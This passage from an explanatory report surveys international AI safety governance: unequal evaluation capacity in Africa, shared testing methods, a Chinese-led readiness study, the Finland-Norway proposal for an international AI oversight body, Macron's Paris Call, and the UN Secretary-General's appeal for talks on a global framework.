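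Okolo and Raji reviewed research, statistics and policy documents. They report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, and that many trained researchers move abroad. Local priorities can also differ. The African Union's AI strategy, for example, covers environmental risks such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, as well as threats to African languages, knowledge and values. A government that imported Britain's cyberattack tests could not use them to assess any of these risks.

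The network offers some support for Okolo and Raji's argument. Kenya is its only African member, and it has none from Latin America. The joint guidance builds on a draft from NIST, which noted that the emerging consensus reflected many of its own centre's efforts. Still, Okolo and Raji mostly document unequal resources and influence, which doesn't establish that a borrowed test has changed any particular government's policy. Local rules can also be weak. The same chapter reports that critics of a Kenyan AI bill said it lacked effective means of enforcement.

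Shared measurement lets a country check claims for itself. If a company advertises a model as safe in Kiswahili, Kenyan evaluators can run a published test, add their own fraud tasks and show where the model fails. The company could dismiss their findings more easily if they used a method that others didn't recognise. Kenya contributed only ten of the about 80 fraud tasks, but those ten became part of the test in every language.

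A country can use shared methods to check a company's claim only if somebody has written a test for that claim and the country has evaluators who can use the model. Sharing methods therefore reduces dependence most for countries that already have some capacity. The poorest may go from relying on a company's claims to relying on another government's. Money to write local tests would help them more than another guide to running existing ones.

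Governments can also draw on guidance from China. A World Internet Conference readiness study, written by a group largely from Chinese institutions with contributors from several other countries, scored 24 countries on 22 indicators across six dimensions. Most governments did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed.

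The writing group wants more countries to have usable evaluation tools, which would meet a real need. But the 22 indicators also reflect someone's choices about what to measure, and the study excludes military uses of AI. A government that finds the network too American would still depend on other people's choices if it adopted a Chinese-led list.

### A proposal for an international body

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

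1. Companies should accept mandatory tests before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

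Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred that model but wanted to keep other options open in case some governments rejected anything run by the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of his interview with Politico, took this as a reference to Trump. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the idea.

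The Finnish president's list had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. Five of the network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five (the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea) did not, and neither did China, which is not a member.

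Without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, the institution could set standards and hold meetings but would have few frontier labs to inspect. The world leaders' appeal for global oversight isn't binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Thresholds would be hard to agree on, because nine institutes could not always agree whether an agent had behaved safely.

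In November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched a separate Paris Call, which Stubb supported. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut their models down. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, which could be valuable to institutes that can't get early access themselves. But the French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Japan's prime minister stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models.

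The institution Stubb and Støre proposed does not yet exist. Later in November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start the talks.
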